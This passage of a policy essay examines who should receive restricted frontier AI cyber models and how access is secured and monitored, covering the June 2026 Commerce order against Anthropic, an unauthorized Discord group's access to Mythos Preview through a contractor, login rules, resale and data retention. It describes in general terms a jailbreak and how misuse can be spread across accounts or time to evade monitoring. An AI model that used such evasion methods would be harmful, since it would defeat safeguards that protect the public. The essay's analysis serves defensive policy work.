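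Either of the first two methods could have repeated the failure in the Super Micro case, where the Southeast Asian company allegedly attested to a false end use and then staged its warehouse for two inspections. A signal is harder to fake. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within *t* seconds must come from a distance of at most *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometers. A reply from Guangzhou, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler who delays the reply can only make the chip look farther away.

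A wooden box or a dummy server cannot reply to a location check. If Super Micro's servers had been reporting their location every week, the missing reports in May 2025 would have been a reason to ask questions that month rather than in August. A missing report doesn't prove diversion, since the chip may be switched off or in a secure facility without an internet connection, so somebody still has to follow it up. The method also depends on nobody extracting the key. It cannot show who is using a chip, so a server in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

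The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia has a larger interest in avoiding it and could easily have denied his account.

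By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Banks said that Senator Tom Cotton also had a measure in the package, as Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported. That measure may be the Chip Security Act, since Cotton introduced the Senate version. The Senate had not yet passed the defense bill.

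The Commerce Department has moved on its own to close the route through third countries. On November 16 it announced that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Officials will therefore review many buyers that only the seller used to check. The exception could be large. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Unless Commerce also looks at who owns and funds a buyer, a company with an American address, as Janford Realtor had, may qualify for the exception.

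## Whether companies or governments should choose the recipients

The Commerce Department decides whether a US company can sell advanced chips to a buyer in China. At the start of June 2026, AI companies still chose the recipients of their restricted models themselves. By the end of the month, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, then approved a list of organizations that could regain access to one of them.

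### Four weeks in June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can give the government a qualifying model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

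On June 12, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

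Amazon and other companies had warned the government that users could jailbreak the models, meaning get around their safeguards. Lutnick gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique the company believed was responsible, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that Anthropic said other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

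On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US companies, agencies and other institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time".

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company had shown the government its plans, and officials had asked it to start small. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials were approving customers one by one. OpenAI released the model generally on July 9.

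On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations.

| Step | Legal basis | Public criteria for recipients |
|---|---|---|
| June 2: order on voluntary review | The president's general powers | Two broad aims: secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure |
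| June 12: license requirement for Anthropic | Export control law | None, apart from nationality |
| June 26: partial return of Mythos 5 | Exemption from the June 12 requirement | None from the government; Anthropic described the recipients as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June 26: limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | None |
| June 30: end of the license requirement | Withdrawal of the June 12 requirement | None |

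The limit on Mythos 5 (last row) continued after Anthropic no longer needed a license, and its only obvious legal basis was the company's own agreement to it.

### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which binds only the company that receives it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets officials require a license when an item might reach a foreign military's intelligence service.

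Lutnick stretched the regulation on military intelligence, which applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, to cover every foreigner. Treating remote use of a model as an export is also a stretch. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable receives neither. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access, and it would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had it.

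An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The government withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, which probably gave the customer most of what it wanted from the suit. The withdrawal also made a court less likely to decide whether the next such order would be legal.

### Who lost access, and who got it back

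Nobody outside Anthropic kept access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 after June 12, though customers could still use its other models. Parts of the NSA, whose director decides which models are dangerous enough to review, also lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements.

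American organizations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the European Union had to ask Washington for access instead of Anthropic. Press reports listed the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as a member of Project Glasswing, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* indicates that it was still negotiating terms when the order arrived. ENISA therefore probably lost promised access rather than a tool it was already using. By September it was testing Mythos 5 for defensive work only, but it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

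The order may not have caused the whole delay. Anthropic had proposed access in late May, and the two sides argued for months about what ENISA could do with the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, did not receive 5.1 either. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them. The White House said this was "because they're American companies".

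An allied government can reasonably conclude that a good record and a signed contract with Anthropic do not secure its access. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the cutoff undermined the administration's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, predicts that such cutoffs will push countries toward building their own models or using Chinese ones with downloadable weights. Several countries were already doing this before June, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Still, one overnight shutdown gives a foreign hospital or power company good reason to keep a substitute ready.

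### The framework and the list

In mid-July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), CNBC reported that the program would also give officials the power to approve every recipient on Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, which supports the official's account. But after what had happened to Anthropic, a company might well have hesitated to decline.

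On August 4, officials showed the voluntary framework to a group of companies but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people at the briefings who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the government's review, the developer must limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs. The sources could not say who the trusted partners would be, or whether a foreign government could be one.

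Open-weight models are exempt, which makes the government's choice of recipients less useful, because an attacker who is not a trusted partner can download one. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Keeping the hacking test secret is easy to defend, since publishing it would help developers train models to pass it, but that argument does not apply to the definition of a trusted partner. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that only the big companies have read the rules.

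The White House still had not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so companies that wanted trusted-partner status had no published standard to meet. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described the status as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

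By December, Anthropic was again deciding most applications for its cybersecurity program. The program's instructions called for joint review with the US government only for Specialized Access, the most permissive tier. This seems to conflict with CNBC's report that officials would approve every recipient, but the two may concern different decisions. The trusted-partner program covers models not yet available to the public, while the verification program covers models already on sale and loosens their safeguards for people who pass. If so, the government has the most influence over who gets a model first, and companies over who gets fewer restrictions later.

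### What Congress is considering

As of December 4, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models but had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to stop a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on the choice of recipients |
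|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Companies keep choosing unless the regulator blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The regulator could gain influence over early recipients |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for some harms | Officials might learn more about how recipients use a model |

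The effects in the last column are inferences, because the proposals mainly regulate models, not their users. The MONITOR Act's effect would depend largely on what counts as a release. If giving a model to 50 vetted companies counts, the regulator could block the release until the developer removes any company the regulator distrusts. If only a public launch counts, a developer could keep a model in a private program indefinitely and choose every member itself.

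The draft SAFE AI Act's liability rule would probably give developers little extra reason to investigate their customers. It covers a model's unintended actions against third parties, such as an AI agent breaking into a system nobody told it to attack. It doesn't seem to cover an approved customer who deliberately orders a break-in. Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

Any of the three would give the power to stop a model a firmer legal basis than the June 12 letter does, but none of the powers described here would entitle a security firm to know why a developer had turned it down.

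### What companies know and what they gain

A developer knows what its model can do and can see what recipients ask for. It can compare an applicant's account of their work with a month of requests, while a government official would have only the account. Developers can also approve people quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security would probably struggle to keep up, since even 100,000 applications would be more than three times its export license load in 2025.

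In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to government selection becoming the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including developers and businesses. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access could make the United States lose its lead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Both have a point about defenders, who can fix flaws only if they have the tools to find them. But OpenAI's customers waited less than two weeks for GPT-5.6, which is a minor drawback if the extra testing exposed a serious problem. OpenAI also earns more from a broad release, so it has a financial interest in the default it prefers.

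The same conflict of interest affects individual approvals. An AI company earns money by admitting a customer, just as a chip distributor does by accepting an order. The company would suffer if that customer caused a disaster, but any one customer is unlikely to cause one, while the payment is certain. A company may also be slow to suspend a large customer that it admitted itself.

Companies can also overlook recipients whom the public would put first. In April, when Anthropic was choosing alone, some US government agencies had Mythos Preview but the government's cyber defense agency, CISA, did not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA helps protect banks and power plants, so a selection process designed around public safety would probably have put it near the top.

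Security firms also worry that AI laboratories will decide which firms in their industry succeed. Suppose two firms of similar skill bid to test a bank's defenses, and only one can use Mythos to write exploits. The bank will probably hire that one, and the firm can then cite the contract when it next applies for access. Anthropic also has its own code-scanning service, which competes for some of the same work as the firms whose applications it judges. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has refused a firm access to protect its own sales, but a refused firm cannot rule this out.

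### What governments know and whom they favor

Some of the most important facts about an applicant are secret. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service controls a company, while a developer checking the company's registration papers would find nothing wrong. In June, US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. If the officials were right, Anthropic had either missed those links or judged them less serious than the officials did.

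The June 12 order is weaker evidence for the government's advantage. The warning that led to it came from private companies, and Anthropic traced the warning to a technique its own staff could test. Officials responded with a rule about nationality, which had little to do with the problem. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and most of the people the order targeted had never tried to misuse the model.

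Governments have powers that companies lack. They can search criminal records, demand documents and prosecute an applicant who lies. They can also act fast in an emergency. A Commerce spokesman defended the June episode by pointing out that the government had addressed its concerns within two weeks. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for a hearing would have been reckless.

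Officials can misuse the same powers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. The center, a liberal think tank, presents these as hypothetical examples and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether such an action is meant to protect security or punish a company.

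Frequent reversals are a problem even if every official acts in good faith. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile. A utility that builds its defenses around a restricted model needs to know it will still have the model next month, but Lutnick expressly reserved the right to remove any organization from his list.

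### Combining the two

Requiring approval from both a company and a government can keep out more dishonest applicants than relying on either alone, but it can also refuse more honest ones. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants from earlier, vetting admits one dishonest applicant and refuses about 50 honest ones. If the government adds a second check of the same quality and the two make their mistakes independently, the expected number of dishonest recipients falls to 0.2, while the number of honest applicants refused rises to about 97.

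If the developer and the government read the same certificates and contracts, their checks would not be independent. A forged contract that fooled Anthropic would probably fool an official too. The government's check is most useful when it draws on different information, so the government should focus on what only it knows, such as hidden foreign control, and leave proof of professional experience to the developer. If the government did not object to an applicant within a fixed number of days, the developer could grant access.

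An independent body could set common standards and employ people with security clearances who could see intelligence files. It would not lose a sale by refusing an applicant. It could also check each applicant once for several developers, so a firm would not have to prove the same facts to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, or be able to try one after failing the check for the other.

No such body exists. RUSI names several groups that could develop shared standards, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and its own Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce. It concedes that such work tends to move more slowly than governments in a crisis, and suggests agreeing on a few basic disclosure rules first. It also argues that common standards would help developers resist political pressure, because a company negotiating alone with a government has little leverage. That seems right,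 though a standard written by the leading developers could also suit their existing customers.

If developers paid the shared vetting body and could choose among competing bodies, they might choose the most lenient. If the government paid, it could cut the body's budget after a decision it disliked. Charging every developer a fixed fee, regardless of how many applicants are approved, would reduce both risks. A shared body would also create a new risk, because one mistake would give a dishonest applicant access to every company's models.

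Until such a body exists, it is probably best for developers to decide ordinary applications and for the government to have clear legal authority to object. The government should have the larger role when a model could help cause mass deaths, because the loss from a wrongful approval would fall mostly on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

### Reasons and appeals

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that Lutnick had given no specifics. A security firm that Anthropic refuses could make much the same complaint, since in its December instructions the company promises a decision but not reasons or an appeal. The government's process is no better, because the executive order creates no rights enforceable in court.

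Older systems show that giving reasons and allowing appeals are both possible in sensitive work. Pathogen laboratories can appeal the loss of a registration, and nuclear workers who lose their certification normally get written reasons and can ask for a hearing.

Even rather good vetting can refuse mostly honest people, which is a strong argument for allowing appeals. In the invented pool, about 50 of the roughly 54 people refused are honest. Some of those refusals will come from simple errors, such as confusing a firm with another of the same name, which applicants could easily correct if they were told about them.

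But an appeals panel that is too generous would undo the vetting. Suppose it admits 40 of the 50 honest people and one of the four dishonest ones. One in 41 people admitted would then be dishonest, far above the tolerable rate in the original example, which was below one in 1,000. A panel should overturn a refusal because the applicant disproves a fact behind it or supplies stronger evidence, not because a second reader is more sympathetic. It can also offer a lower tier of access, where a mistake does less harm.

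Giving reasons also carries risks. A detailed explanation could reveal an informant or show a dishonest applicant which document to forge better next time. A developer can limit both risks by giving the reason for a refusal without the evidence, such as that it could not confirm the client reference or that it considers the risk of diversion too high. Where the evidence is classified, someone with a security clearance who took no part in the decision and has no stake in the outcome could read the file and check whether it supports the refusal.

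Appeals also matter when access ends, because losing a model during a security incident may harm an organization more than never having had it. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review whenever the executive branch restricts a model, and would consider letting Congress override the decision. For a single recipient, a quick internal review is more practical than a lawsuit. The developer can suspend access first and hear the objection within days, much as nuclear sites take a worker off the job before deciding whether she is unfit.

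## How access is kept with the approved recipient and monitored

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people outside the approved companies began using the model.

### The unauthorized users of Mythos Preview

The users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the group on April 21, citing documents and an anonymous source. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group reportedly used that person's access and its own knowledge of Anthropic's systems to get in. It had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models, according to press accounts quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord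 Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026).

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had used Mythos regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg reported it. The source said the members had not used the model for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic did not name the vendor and, as of early December, does not appear to have published its findings.

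No approved company is known to have done anything wrong. The group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so stricter vetting of applicants would not have kept it out. If the group's requests really were harmless, filters for dangerous requests would not have caught it either. Someone would have had to check whether the people using the access were the people Anthropic had given it to. The group's access still worked when the story appeared, so Anthropic had probably not discovered the group before then.

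David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a year (an invented rate), independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 5,000 people would be 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%. It would be about 7% among 75 people, the limit for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and about 2.5% among the 25 allowed for Specialized Access. Seat limits therefore greatly reduce the risk at any one organization, but they reduce it less for the program as a whole, because 1,000 organizations with 25 users each still have 25,000 users in total.

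A group of hobbyists with a well-placed member got in, which shows that a spy could have too. It does not support Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have the model.

### Logins, keys and devices

Even after approving the right person, a developer has to make sure that nobody else uses the account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check at admission links a real person to an account, while the login method protects that account at each sign-in.

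A fake login page can steal a user's password. It can also steal a six-digit code from the user's phone and pass it to the real site within seconds, so the code adds little protection. Phishing-resistant methods use a secret cryptographic key instead. The user's device signs a challenge from the website with this key, and the signature works only for that site's real address, so a fake page can't use it to log in.

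Software usually signs in with an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as if they were the customer. If the customer replaces its keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through a system the customer already trusts and gets a credential that soon expires.

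The two companies had these requirements in early December 2026.

| Access | Security requirements |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Anthropic Defense from December 15 | Phishing-resistant login; no static or long-lived API keys |
| Anthropic Red Team | Phishing-resistant login; API keys turned off; company-domain accounts; devices the organization controls; outbound network controls; background checks |
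| Anthropic Specialized | Everything for Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, individuals | Paid plan; Advanced Account Security; a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Single sign-on |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Everything for Red, plus approved network addresses for API access by default |

Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to attest that they replace API keys every seven days, but its developer console setup instructions require them to turn keys off. The table gives the stricter rule.

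With single sign-on, employees log in through their employer's system, so the employer can close all of a dismissed employee's accounts in one place. If access is limited to approved network addresses, a stolen key won't work from anywhere else. Outbound network controls limit where the organization's computers can send data, which makes it harder for an intruder to copy out an exploit the model has written.

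Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules. A workspace (a separate area within a customer's account) stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. But Anthropic relies solely on the customer to confirm that a laptop belongs to the company or that an employee passed a background check.

Both developers let a customer confine the restricted model to part of its organization. Anthropic advises customers with several tiers to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the looser safeguards take effect after approval only when an administrator turns them on for particular users or for a particular project other than the default one. An employee who uses the model to write documentation therefore doesn't need access to the version that writes exploits.

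OpenAI is especially strict with individuals. They need a physical key whose secret cannot be copied to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Existing users had until October 1 to comply. Anyone who later drops below the requirements can lose approval and must apply again. Users who recover an account with a recovery key face a 48-hour wait. Support staff cannot reset the login, so an impostor cannot talk them into handing over an account, but a researcher who loses every key may never get back in.

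Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, argues in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that they disrupt the trade in compromised accounts. Yubico has a commercial interest in this claim, but its argument is sound for stolen accounts. A criminal can sell one stolen password to 100 buyers but can give a physical key to only one. The key does much less to stop a recipient who wants to share access, because he can log in himself and enter other people's questions.

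A stronger login method alone might also have changed little in the April incident, since the contractor's employee presumably had a valid login. Allowing connections only from company devices or approved network addresses would have made it harder for his friends to join in. But Anthropic's requirements for each tier apply to customers, and its program page does not cover suppliers. A developer should hold the contractors who test its models to rules at least as strict as those for its customers, because contractors may get access to a model before anyone else.

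OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked the users to apply again. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't explain what the fault was or how many people it affected.

### Customers and resale

Even a recipient with perfect account security can give outsiders access to the model by building a product on it. Anthropic sorts services for outside customers by how much control the customer has over the model.

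| Type | What the customer can do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receives finished work that the recipient's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Uses a tool built on the model, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Can, for example, write prompts for the model | Not available |

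A scanner that checks a customer's code and returns a list of flaws could be a constrained product. If the maker adds a chat box that lets customers ask how to exploit those flaws, the product becomes unconstrained. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for constrained products in October, so it has loosened this rule cautiously, starting with defensive tools whose traffic it can check. A recipient that serves customers without approval can lose its access.

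OpenAI's written rules are stricter. They forbid recipients to resell Daybreak access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for customers. The onboarding guide also excludes "externally offered security services", which seems to rule out a testing firm's ordinary client work. Yet OpenAI allows recipients to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization. These two rules could leave a consultancy unsure whether it may use the model for a client who has given written permission.

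OpenAI directs companies with outside customers to a separate partner program. *Daybreak Defense Network* lists security vendors that build on OpenAI's models, including CrowdStrike, which uses the cyber models to help its customers decide which cloud risks to fix first. In effect, the ban allows only intermediaries that OpenAI has chosen itself.

Neither company can enforce a resale rule just by writing it into the terms. A recipient that secretly sells access is like a data center that rents out restricted chips, because the approved party still holds the item while someone else uses it. The best evidence of resale is probably in the recipient's traffic. If a small security team suddenly starts sending requests around the clock, in nine languages and concerning 40 unrelated companies, it may well be selling access. The developer can see that pattern only if it keeps records.

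### Why developers keep records

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos models took effect on June 9, 2026. It also covers the public Fable versions, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists alongside Mythos.

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. A filter that discards each request after checking it would handle most of them correctly but miss the repeated attempts by one person, which a system could detect by comparing the requests.

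Requests can also become suspicious in combination. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

Under Anthropic's default arrangement, automated systems scan the stored conversations and flag possible harm. Anthropic's staff cannot normally read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after a flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do this. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

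An attacker can try to get around the 30-day storage period by spreading out suspicious requests. Someone who makes one a week never has more than about five in storage at a time. The slower pace still hinders the attacker, particularly if defenders are fixing flaws in the meantime.

### Customers who want no records kept

Many businesses had bought AI services on the promise of zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. A bank or law firm may have promised its own clients that no outside company will store their information. In a statement that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that its rule would be unpopular with such customers and acknowledged a risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

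OpenAI instead announced a way to keep offering zero data retention on August 19, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic has since developed its own alternative, working on the design with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* introduces it.

| | Anthropic's default | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
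|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who receives a flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer; OpenAI receives only its category and severity |
| Who can read what was flagged | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

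Both alternatives let software look for patterns across conversations without showing the conversations to the developer's staff. They differ most when the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic's system sends its warnings to the customer, which works well if a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the employer wants to know. But if the customer's owners are misusing the model, the warnings go to them. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what Anthropic would learn in that case.

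OpenAI learns that something has happened and can act without the customer's agreement, but its staff have to decide with very little information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 conversations involve misuse, and that the software catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise about 109 flags, only nine of them correct. Sorting them out is harder for a reviewer who sees only "exploit development, high severity" than for one who can read the conversations, especially when the customer has approval to develop exploits. An honest customer can appeal by sharing the conversation. A refusal to share it would also be informative, although a hospital may have good legal reasons to refuse.

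Other difficulties are technical. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the open problems with such systems. Updates are a problem because a customer that has checked what the monitoring software does must also be able to trust the next version.

OpenAI planned to start introducing Private Safety Processing in September. By December, it generally required the system for GPT-6 Cyber projects that keep no data. Anthropic's alternative was still not generally available, and the company had temporarily exempted some customers from data retention.

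An organization that already has that exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the Cyber Verification Program internally with zero retention. Anthropic's filters still check each request, but the company can't compare requests with one another, which it considers necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. Large, regulated companies are probably the safest to exempt because they are easy to identify and have their own security teams, but they also have many employees, any of whom could misuse the access or lose a password.

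By default, the program also requires that people can review automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support this, so Anthropic offered the program there only to organizations with an exemption. Oddly, a customer with permission to keep no records could therefore join through Bedrock, but one willing to let Anthropic review its traffic could not.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

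Checking accounts one at a time fails against someone who controls many. Anthropic reports that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. OpenAI warns of attackers who coordinate across accounts, repeatedly probe its safeguards or disguise threats as routine research. Distillers also spread their activity across fake accounts.

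If an attacker splits a 500-request job across 100 accounts, each account makes five requests, which looks like light use by a new customer. The developer has to link the accounts through things they share, such as a payment method, a device, a network address or nearly identical prompts.

Vetting makes networks of fraudulent accounts more expensive to create. A fraudster can open 1,000 ordinary accounts with 1,000 email addresses, but opening as many in a restricted program would require 1,000 people with real identity documents and, at OpenAI, 1,000 security keys. Stealing or renting an approved account is likely to be cheaper. As admission gets stricter, approved accounts become more valuable to thieves, so the developer has to protect them better.

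Storing data with customers may make it harder to find these networks. If each customer's conversations are stored in a separate cloud account, software can still compare requests within one company. In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts" but does not explain whether this includes different customers' accounts.

### The RUSI framework

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often need deeper access than customers do. A month after the Mythos incident, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) proposed common rules for them in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper drew on three workshops in late 2025 and on advice from 39 experts. Google supported the project.

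The framework has seven categories of security risk:

| Risk | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the model itself |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone rebuilds its abilities, for example by distilling it |
| Model manipulation | Someone tampers with the model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around its safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals the model or sensitive data by mistake |
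| Credential compromise | An outsider gets hold of a login |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended |

Hurel and colleagues treat the use of a model as a weapon as a possible result of these failures. Their matrix gives a rough severity rating for each of the seven risks under six types of access, which range from sending the model questions to examining its internal workings, training data or the computers it runs on. A developer can look up the access an evaluator needs, see which risks are most serious and choose controls to match. They also assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

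Its principles are familiar from computer security. People should have only the access their task requires, and only for as long as they need it, and developers should plan for an unauthorized user eventually getting in. For the contractor in April, this would have meant giving access only to the models under test, ending that access on a set date and watching for unfamiliar users. Any of these measures might have limited what the Discord group could reach or how long it stayed.

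The severity ratings rest on expert judgment because there are too few public incidents to count, and Hurel and colleagues accept that their list is incomplete. They also limited the framework to independent evaluators of closed models, so it doesn't cover government regulators. Extending it to ordinary recipients is fairly easy in one respect, since most of them only send questions and read answers. Scale is harder to handle, because a developer can agree on individual terms with a dozen evaluators, but a program with thousands of recipients needs controls that software can apply and check.

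The framework ends by proposing common names for levels of access, shared security standards, and regular revision as threats change. Common names would already be useful, because "Red" at OpenAI and "Red Team" at Anthropic sound alike but come with different models, security requirements and rules about clients. A firm that has qualified for one cannot assume it is ready for the other.

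## What transfers to restricted models and what does not

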